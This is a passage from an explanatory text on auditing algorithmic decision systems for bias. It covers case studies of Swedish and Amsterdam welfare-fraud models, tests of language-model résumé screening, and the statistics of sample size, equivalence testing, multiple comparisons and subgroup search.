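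Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used such a model for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists, examined the model with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. The agency would not confirm whether it had trained its models on random samples, or how many people the models had flagged. The journalists got their data from the agency's supervisory body, which had collected it for a critical report in 2018.

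According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and recorded whether investigators had found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them. The agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, about one in 930 of the year's 977,730 applicants.

The random cases supplied two figures that the model's cases could not: the size of each group and how often its members made mistakes. Men were 43.94 per cent of the random sample, so about 429,600 of all the applicants were men and about 548,100 were women. The journalists could then calculate:

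*selection rate of women = women the model selected ÷ all women who applied*

*false positive rate of women = women the model selected who had made no mistake ÷ all women who had made no mistake*

The denominator of the second formula is the number of women who applied, multiplied by the share of randomly checked women whose applications were correct.

In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. It also selected other groups more often, including people with a foreign background (those born abroad or with two parents born abroad).

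| Comparison | How many times as likely the model was to select them | The same, among people who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No degree, compared with a degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 |
| Below median income, compared with above it | 2.97 | Over 3 |

A sample of only the cases the model selected would have made it look much less biased. In those cases, investigators found mistakes only 1.08 times as often for men as for women. They found mistakes 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background, which the agency could have cited as a reason to select people with a foreign background. Comparing these rates tests predictive parity, which requires data only on the selected cases, while calculating the false positive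 rate also requires data on people the model did not select.

The random sample had only about 460 men and 587 women, so it could have missed a modest difference in how often men and women made mistakes. Lighthouse Reports resampled the data 10,000 times and reported that the main disparities were statistically significant. The journalists had no access to the model and could not explain the disparities. They also could not study combinations such as women with a foreign background, because they had received a separate table for each characteristic.

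The agency's own fairness check also used the random cases, but its criterion was so loose that even a good sample was of little use. The agency compared each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected, and treated a difference as a concern only if the share had doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. On the 2017 data, only the result for higher education failed, and it passed the next step. By this standard, men's share could fall from 44 per cent to just over 22 per cent without a warning, which would make women almost 2.8 times as likely as men to be investigated.

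The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings, but said that wrongly selecting some groups for investigation more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always made the final decision. That decision determines who loses benefits, but the journalists' claim was about who has to go through an investigation.

Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025 and closed it that November because the welfare agency had stopped using the system. The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had stopped to assess whether the system complied with the new European AI regulation. The agency had no plans to restart the system, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

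The same agency also uses a profile without random checks. It compensates employers for high sick-pay costs and uses the profile to choose claims for manual review. *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a report by the Swedish social insurance inspectorate, found that the agency considered the profile accurate but had not followed this up. Most of the reviewed claims were refused, but the most common reason was that the employer had not answered a request for more information, so the refusals do not prove that the profile was accurate. The inspectorate concluded that the profile was hard to evaluate without random selections. Unless the agency reviews a random set of the other claims, it cannot know how many of those employers would also have failed to answer.

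The drawback of random checks is that they put people under investigation whom nobody suspects. Interviewing a few job applicants at random, or making a few loans that the lender expects to lose money on, also has drawbacks. But these practices provide the only cases whose selection did not depend on the system under examination.

### Amsterdam's test and its pilot

A claim about a system that is not yet in use concerns future decisions, which a sample drawn today can't include. Even if the sample perfectly represents last year's decisions, the auditor has to assume that future decisions will resemble them. Amsterdam tested that assumption with Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications needed investigation.

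Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant and excluded sex, nationality and other protected attributes. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city trained the model on past investigations, 3,400 of them according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of a joint inquiry by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process.

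The city chose its criterion in advance:

*false positive share of a group = people in the group wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group*

This share differs from the false positive rate, which divides by only the people who did not need investigating. The city preferred the share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city first ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers for comparison, which few organisations do. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to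 wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then corrected the model by *reweighting* its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between migration background and errors in the data used to retrain the model. On the earlier data, the gaps between Western and non-Western nationalities and between Dutch citizens and others almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

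In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations than before, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

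Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life does. That would explain the extra investigations but not which groups they fell on. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and chance may have played a part. The city had kept this correction because it worked on the earlier applications, which did not guarantee that it would work on others. Published accounts of the pilot also differ. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

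The pilot's manager said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to refine it, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city had already measured.

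### Artificial applicants

Testers can avoid the shortage of real records by inventing applications. This also lets them change one detail at a time, as in the paired tests, and know the right answer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) builds résumé comparisons with a known better candidate, so one test can measure both whether a model chooses well and whether it treats groups alike.

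But invented applications come from no population. Nobody can state the chance that a given real application had of entering the test, so the result is an average over whatever the tester wrote. It carries over to real hiring only if the model behaves in much the same way with real applications, and with the instructions that an employer really gives it. (New York's rules on hiring tools allow invented test data in some cases, which a later section takes up.)

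Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the second condition. They changed the names on real information technology résumés to suggest race and sex, then had language models decide whom to interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

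The researchers then added details that an employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small, an open model, went from a gap of 2 percentage points to one of 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also required them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

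So the bare prompts did not predict the models' decisions in a more realistic setting. The models' explanations did not reveal the problem either. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their realistic prompts were still simpler than real screening and generally lacked a detailed job description. Developers have since replaced the models tested in the study.

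*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared contrived tests of bias with more realistic writing tasks, and found that using the contrived tests to choose the least biased model was no better than choosing at random. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that models' answers about gender changed when the prompt made it more obvious that they were being tested. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and companies, and found that all five favoured women, even when the prompt told them to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

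However, the direction of the bias depends on the test. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested tended to favour variants that suggested the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man. A test that varied only names would have missed this bias, and removing names from applications would not have prevented it.

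Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, asking them to rate, accept or rank candidates with different names for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Their prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with minimal prompts, so the results do not conflict.

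The newer study shows how much the design of a test can affect its result. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them as tied every time. When the models were given an open question about the purpose of the request, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 2 per cent when the candidates also differed in quality, as real ones do. The advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect on the rankings, though the data do not rule out that the two effects are equal.

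Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a sampling mistake of their own. When they reworded the instructions and reran part of the hiring test, they seemed to find a gap of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the groups in that part had received different applications. When the researchers compared matching applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

### When a verdict expires

An audit measures the gap in selection rates for one rule and one set of applicants. A change in either can alter the gap, as the lender's new branch and higher cut-off showed. After such a change, the old figure no longer supports a claim about current decisions.

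Language models change especially fast, and an employer that rents one may have little control over when it changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same paired résumé test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of résumés for real job postings, and the résumés in each pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points. Of the models released in 2024 or later, some showed no significant gap and the rest favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points.

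OpenAI's models alone went through all three results:

| Model | Released | Racial gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white candidates |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

If an employer had audited the first model and then upgraded to the second, its audit would have reported bias in the opposite direction from the new model's. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave may explain the trend, but their test cannot show the cause.

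Auditing every update from the beginning would be slow and expensive, so researchers have asked when an old audit can still apply to a new model. A 2022 proposal would require the new model to give the same answers as the old one on all the cases the auditor used. But the method needs enough cases to determine almost everything about the model, so an owner who has to preserve all those answers can barely change it.

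Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, allow individual answers to change as long as the gap stays the same. The owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's answers and discloses the family of models from which any replacement will come. The auditor estimates the current gap and then looks for the models in that family that would produce the same gap on the same population, because the old verdict carries over only to those models.

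Suppose a lender's model approves 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. A new model could approve entirely different people at the same rates, and the audit of the gap would still hold. If the new model approved 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the lender would need a new audit.

The size of the gap, the population, and the family of models that the owner disclosed therefore have to stay fixed. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor with enough cases can identify the acceptable replacements in any finite family, to within a chosen margin of error, but that this is impossible for some infinite families. The guarantee covers only the property that the auditor measured, so a replacement with the same gap in approval rates could still refuse many more of the women who would have repaid.

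The owner has to keep sampling because different kinds of people may apply next year, even if the owner promises to keep to a family of models. If the Swedish agency had spread its 1,047 random checks evenly over 2017, it would have made about 20 a week. At that rate, a sudden change in who was applying might have taken months to show up, and the agency would have needed to keep cases from before and after the change separate.

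## How many decisions are enough

Even a random sample may be too small to show anything. The number of decisions an auditor needs depends on the exact claim, how often the system selects people, and how many groups the claim covers. If the claim covers only last year's decisions and the auditor has all of them, the auditor can calculate the impact ratio directly. Sample size matters when the auditor has only some of the decisions, or when the claim is about how the system would treat more applicants of the same kind. In both cases, even a large sample must be representative.

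### When a test finds nothing

The usual way to compare two selection rates is the *two-proportion z-test*. If p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the rates in samples of n₁ and n₂ people, and p̂ is the rate in both samples combined, then:

*z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) ÷ √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))*

The denominator is the *standard error*, the typical size of the difference that chance would produce between groups with the same true rate. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only one time in 20.

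Suppose an employer selects 15 of 30 men and 10 of 30 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. The combined rate is 25/60, the standard error is 0.127, and z is 0.167/0.127 = 1.31, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the employer had selected 36 of 72 men and 24 of 72 women, the rates would be the same, but z would be 2.03 and the difference would be significant.

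The test assumes that the true rates are equal (the *null hypothesis*) unless the data strongly contradict this. With only thirty people per group, the evidence is rarely strong enough to reject that assumption. In the example, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.24.

Treating a non-significant result as proof of fairness is a well-known mistake, but it still appears in new statistical work. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each group's rate is from the overall average, with a margin of error that doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution. If the margin includes a gap of zero for every group, the auditor issues a "certificate of fairness". The margins may be accurate, but the employer with 30 men and 30 women would get a certificate. A company could improve its chances by handing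 over fewer records, because that would widen the margins.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If an employer selects 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 49.5 per cent of 100,000 women, z is 2.24. The difference is statistically significant, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.99 and few people would object to it.

### Making unfairness the hypothesis to reject

An auditor who wants to show that a system is fair can start by assuming that it isn't. This approach is called *equivalence testing*, and drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original. The null hypothesis is that the difference between groups is too large to accept. The auditor concludes that the system is fair enough only if the data rule that out, so a system fails the test when there is too little data.

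The auditor first has to choose a tolerance. If the lowest acceptable ratio is 0.8, the null hypothesis is that the true ratio is 0.8 or less. The test uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, because errors in a ratio are lopsided and taking logarithms makes them roughly symmetrical. If R̂ is the ratio in the sample, then:

*z = (ln R̂ − ln 0.8) ÷ standard error of ln R̂*

The auditor can conclude that the true ratio is above 0.8 if z is more than 1.645. A system with a ratio of exactly 0.8 would pass about 5 per cent of the time. This is a one-sided equivalence test, called a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only that women do not fare much worse than men. A full equivalence test also checks that men do not fare much worse than women.

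If the employer selects 15 of 30 men and 15 of 30 women, the sample ratio is exactly 1, but z is only 0.86. Even identical results from groups of 30 cannot show that the true ratio is above 0.8. In the example with 100,000 people per group, z is about 9 when the tolerance is 0.95. The significance test flagged that employer, but the equivalence test shows that any disadvantage to women is small.

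Adding a tolerance does not help to prove fairness if the null hypothesis is still that the algorithm is fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap is larger than a chosen limit by calculating the smallest gap reasonably compatible with the data. If even that gap is above the limit, the auditor has shown a violation, but if it is below, the true gap could still be above the limit. To show that the gap is acceptable, an auditor would need the largest compatible gap to fall below the limit. The paper presents its main test as a way to certify violations, and offers two others for early warning that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

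### Calculating the sample size

Before collecting data, an auditor can work out how many people an equivalence test needs. The first step is to find the standard error of ln R̂. If a group's true selection rate is *p*, the rate in a sample of *n* people has variance *p(1 − p)/n*. A small error in the rate changes its logarithm by about the error divided by *p*, so the variance of the logarithm is the variance of the rate divided by *p²*:

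*variance of ln p̂ ≈ (1 − p)/(np)*

The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two groups' logarithms, and the variances of independent samples add up. If both groups have *n* people and the same true rate *p*, then:

*standard error of ln R̂ ≈ √(2(1 − p)/(np))*

To pass the test, the sample's result has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above ln 0.8. If the true ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and results will scatter around 0. For 80 per cent of them to pass, 0 has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the pass mark. The distance from ln 0.8 to 0 is 0.223, so it has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors:

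*0.223 = 2.487 × √(2(1 − p)/(np))*

Solving for *n* gives:

*n = 2 × (2.487/0.223)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 248 × (1 − p)/p*

For a tolerance of 0.95, the distance is 0.051 instead of 0.223. The table gives the number of people needed in each group.

| Claim | Half of applicants selected | One in 20 selected |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is above 0.8 | About 250 | About 4,700 |
| The ratio is above 0.95 | About 4,700 | About 89,000 |

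Low selection rates require larger samples because the precision of the ratio depends mainly on how many people the system selects. Showing that the ratio is above 0.95 instead of 0.80 takes about 19 times as large a sample, because 0.95 is 4.35 times closer to a ratio of 1 on a log scale and the sample size grows with the square of that number. The average position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications across all groups, too few to show a ratio above 0.95 even though the models recommended more than half of applicants.

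These figures assume that the groups' true rates are exactly equal. If the system selects 50 per cent of men and the true ratio is 0.9, an auditor needs about 990 people per group to show that the ratio is above 0.8, and about 4,000 if the true ratio is 0.85. If it is exactly 0.8, the chance of passing stays at 5 per cent however much data the auditor collects. The figures also cover only one direction. To show that neither group fares much worse than the other, when both rates are 50 per cent and the tolerance is 0.8, the auditor needs about 344 people per group instead of 250.

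The auditor needs more applicants in total when the groups differ in size. If half of each group succeeds, about 500 applicants are enough when the groups are equal. If women are a tenth of applicants, the auditor needs about 1,380, of whom 138 are women and 1,242 are men. However many men apply, the auditor still needs at least 124 women.

### Small groups and combinations

An employer with enough women and enough Black applicants for both comparisons may still have too few Black women to draw any conclusion about them. Checking race and sex separately does not show how Black women are treated. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A program accepts every Black man and every white woman, and refuses every Black woman and every white man. It accepts half of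 each race and half of each sex, so both comparisons give a ratio of 1.

A program can show this pattern without being designed to. Kearns and colleagues found milder versions after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found large disparities between combined groups even in programs that developers had adjusted to treat the broader groups equally.

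The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes/no attributes divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. An auditor may also care about broader groups defined by only some of the attributes, such as disabled women of any race or age. Each attribute can then be yes, no or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 subgroups, excluding the combination that ignores every attribute and so covers the whole population.

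Suppose an auditor compares each of the 1,024 kinds of people with everyone else, at a selection rate of 50 per cent and a tolerance of 0.8. The auditor would need about 125 people of each kind, or 128,000 in all if they were spread evenly. At a selection rate of 5 per cent, the total would be about 2.4 million. Real populations are uneven, so even these totals would include too few people with the rarest combinations.

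In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how badly a system would have to treat a small group before a test could detect it. If the system refuses 30 per cent of people overall, it would have to refuse at least six in a group of ten; if it refuses half overall, at least nine. If it refuses 90 per cent overall, no test of this kind can detect discrimination against a group of fewer than 35, even if the system refuses all of them. This is because 35 people who each had a 90 per cent chance of refusal would all be refused by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time, and a smaller group would all be refused more often.

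One proposal is to change the test to suit the size of the group. The auditor counts how many people were selected and how many were refused, both inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a test much like the z-test. Otherwise, the auditor starts by treating all possible selection rates as equally plausible, updates their plausibility using the counts, and then simulates thousands of pairs of rates that fit the data, one rate for the group and one for everyone else. The auditor flags the group if the middle 95 per cent of the simulated gaps between the two rates excludes zero.

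Ferrara and colleagues compared this adaptive method with the common practice of flagging any gap above a fixed limit of ten percentage points. They randomly split the COMPAS records 20 times, each time training a model on one part and auditing it on the other. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the adaptive method never did. In census income data, the adaptive method also flagged a large group whose gap was below the fixed limit.

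The adaptive method therefore gives more reliable alarms, but it cannot make up for having too few people in a group. In his thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size the "resolution limit". Auditors should report groups too small for any useful test as untested, because listing them under "no violation found" suggests that these groups were treated fairly.

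### False alarms when testing many groups

An auditor who runs many tests will find some significant differences by chance. If a company uses a perfectly fair tool for 20 jobs and the auditor tests each at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With 772 positions, the number that researchers tested for Black applicants in the pymetrics data, the auditor should expect about 39 false alarms.

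The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 jobs, the auditor flags a job only if its *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal, is 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5 per cent, but it also misses many real disparities.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that are false on average. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank:

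*limit for rank k = k × accepted false discovery rate ÷ number of tests*

The auditor finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, and flags that job and every job ranked above it. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented audit of 20 jobs, with an accepted rate of 5 per cent. The other 15 are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
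|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The auditor would flag all five jobs without any correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one with Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and in some cases when they are related. It does not cover the jobs that the auditor did not flag.

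Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, used this approach on COMPAS records for 6,781 defendants. They tested 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for false positive rates more than five percentage points above the average. They accepted a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, reasoning that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that the program treats it fairly.

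Certification requires a stricter method, which bounds the disparities in all the groups at once. The auditor resamples the data with replacement thousands of times, and each time records the largest error across all groups, after adjusting for group size. The value that this error stays below in 95 per cent of the samples gives a margin for every group. The auditor can then certify any groups with small enough disparities, without naming them in advance. Small groups have wide margins, so few of them will qualify.

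To be shown fair in all 20 jobs, a tool has to pass an equivalence test for every job. The auditor does not need to correct for running 20 tests, because if even one job has a ratio of 0.8 or less, the tool can pass them all only if that job passes by luck, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. But with the 250 men and 250 women per job calculated above, a perfectly fair tool has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test and only about a 1 per cent chance of passing all 20. To raise the chance of passing all 20 to 80 per cent, the auditor needs about 620 men and 620 women for each job.

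### Searching for groups that nobody listed

With enough attributes, the auditor can't list every group to test and has to search for the groups that the program treats worst. The search needs limits, because every program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of the people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fit a chosen kind of description, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted score above some level.

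They measure how unfairly a program treats a group by multiplying two numbers:

*the group's share of the population × the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate*

Estimating this for many groups at once takes a surprisingly small sample. By a standard bound, about 740 people are enough to estimate one share of the population to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating 59,048 shares at once takes only about 2,900, because the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

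That is consistent with the figure of 128,000, which was for estimating the ratio within every small group. Because the measure multiplies by the group's size, small groups hardly affect it. If a program approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of them, the measure is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An auditor who tolerates values up to 0.01 would pass the program. Ferrara and colleagues raise this objection, quoting an earlier survey that warned the measure may not protect small groups.

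The larger obstacle is computation. A computer can quickly check 59,048 subgroups, but 30 yes/no attributes define about 206 trillion. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as a problem called *weak agnostic learning*.

In that problem, a learner sees examples with yes/no labels and has to predict the labels using a rule of a given kind. "Agnostic" means that there may be no rule of that kind that predicts the labels perfectly. "Weak" means that whenever some rule clearly beats a coin toss, the learner has to find one that does too, though not necessarily the best one. More precisely, if some rule is wrong at most 50 − ε per cent of the time, the learner has to find one that is wrong at most 50 − ε′ per cent of the time, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

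To turn an audit into this problem, the auditor treats the program's decisions as the labels and tries to predict them from protected attributes alone. Suppose a program approves half of all applicants but 75 per cent of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Someone who guesses "approved" for members of the group and "refused" for everyone else will be right 60 per cent of the time. If the program were equally likely to approve members and others, the guesses would be right only half the time. (For a group that the program treats badly, the guesses are reversed.) In general, for a program that approves half of applicants:

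*accuracy = ½ + 2 × the group's share of the population × the gap*

A group with a large disparity can be used to construct a rule that does better than a coin toss, and any such rule can be used to find a group with a disparity. A method that solves either problem can therefore be used to solve the other.

Computer scientists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard for many kinds of rules, including simple combinations of attributes. Under standard assumptions, there are populations for which no method can reliably find the unfairly treated group in a practical amount of time as the number of attributes grows. But this result concerns worst-case populations. Ordinary machine-learning methods often find good rules in real data, and auditors can then use them to find disparities in that data. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regression on records about crime in American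 communities, searching groups defined by weighted scores of 18 attributes.

A search that works well for finding unfairness may not be good enough to prove fairness. If it finds a badly treated group, the auditor can confirm the disparity on fresh data, and it no longer matters how the search worked. If it finds nothing, there may be no such group, or the search may have missed one.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), a recent method, illustrates how a search can miss a group. It looks for groups for which a model predicts poorly by splitting people on one attribute at a time. For age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far each person's prediction error differs from the average. If the model predicts equally well at every age, the total should stay fairly close to zero. If the total moves far enough from zero, the method splits the group at the age where this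 happens. It tests all the running totals together, which avoids a separate test, with its own chance of a false alarm, for every possible age. In simulations, it kept false alarms at a satisfactory rate.

But if a model's errors followed the pattern in the example of Black women and white men, neither race nor sex alone would show a difference. The method would not make the first split, so it would never reach the combination.

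### Choosing which cases to test

An auditor who can submit cases to a program can save a lot of effort by choosing them carefully. Suppose a tool passes everyone who scores above a single cut-off on a scale with 1,000 steps. An auditor who knows this can find the cut-off in ten queries by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, and can then work out the tool's decision for every applicant whose score is known. This method works only if the auditor knows that there is just one cut-off.

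*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The auditor trains two small stand-in models to match all the answers so far, while making the gap between groups as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other. The auditor then asks about the cases on which the two disagree most, and repeats this until their gaps are close together.

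The method was tested on a model that scored online comments for hate speech and on GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies of men and women to occupations. The gap is the difference between groups in how well a model ranked correct cases above incorrect ones. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error in the estimated gap to fall below a given level.

| Task | Error | Chosen cases | Random cases from each group |
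|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a model the researchers had deliberately made very biased. That figure is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652. The true gap in the biographies was about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. For the first 100 or so queries on that task, randomly chosen cases gave better estimates. The range between the two stand-in models nearly always contained the true gap for hate speech, but less often for biographies. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating that range as a guarantee when the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited model.

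The method also reduces only the number of queries. The auditor started with about 50,000 cases for each task and already knew the correct answer and the group for each. If an employer has had only 60 applicants, an auditor can easily run all of them through the tool but will still have too few people to estimate the ratio among future applicants.

Mathematical results limit how far an auditor can reduce the number of queries. An auditor who queries the program about random people from *k* groups needs a number of queries proportional to *k/ε²*, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies an auditor who knows what family of models the program belongs to. The auditor submits one person from each group at a time, and the program's owner reveals only how the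 answers compare. The auditor skips any comparison that would have the same result under every model that fits the earlier results.

Some families contain many models that give the same results on a set of comparisons, except that each differs from the others on one comparison. To tell these models apart, an auditor may have to try the comparisons one by one. Ajarra and Basu prove that in the worst case the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of *s*, the size of the largest such set, and *1/ε*, where *ε* is the share of comparisons that the auditor may predict wrongly. For a family with no limit on *s*, an error of 1 per cent requires on the order of 100 queries, and selecting them carefully no longer gives a guaranteed advantage over drawing them at random. Families that are more complex in other ways need more queries.

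In experiments on three standard datasets, their method usually estimated the gap much more accurately after 1,000 queries than random querying did. Reconstructing the whole model sometimes did even better, with almost no error, when the auditor's list of candidate models included the true one. An outside auditor of a commercial product may not have such a list.

The owner may also give false answers to hide a disparity. To counter this, Ajarra and Basu replace each case with many similar ones and take the most common answer. If the owner falsifies up to 40 per cent of answers, and similar cases always have the same true answer, their formula increases the number of queries in an audit from 100 to about 41,500. If the owner can falsify half of the answers or more, the guarantee no longer holds.

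## When people's race or sex is not recorded

To calculate an impact ratio, an organisation has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The simplest way to build a program that is blind to race is never to ask about race, but an organisation that does this has no records for comparing groups. It could instead ask and keep the answers away from the program, as in the design that splits each application on arrival. In practice, many organisations are not allowed to ask, prefer not to, or get no answer.

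### Why the records are missing

American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally bars them from asking about race when someone applies for a credit card, a car loan or a student loan. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that a lender may still invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, but only to check its own compliance. Mortgage lenders do collect this information, which is why so many studies of lending use mortgages.

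Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that American health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because the data is expensive to collect and partly because people are reluctant to give their race, fearing it could lead to discrimination.

If only some people answer, as at pymetrics, the result depends on which people answer. Suppose an employer selects 120 of 200 white applicants (60 per cent) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45 per cent), so the impact ratio is 0.75. If half of the Black applicants decline to answer but are selected at the same rate as the other half, the measured rate is still 45 per cent.

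Now suppose the employer sends its survey after the decision, and everyone it selected replies but only half of those it rejected do. The measured selection rates are 120/160 = 75 per cent and 90/145 = 62 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.83 and passes the four-fifths rule, even though rejected applicants of both races were equally likely to reply.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

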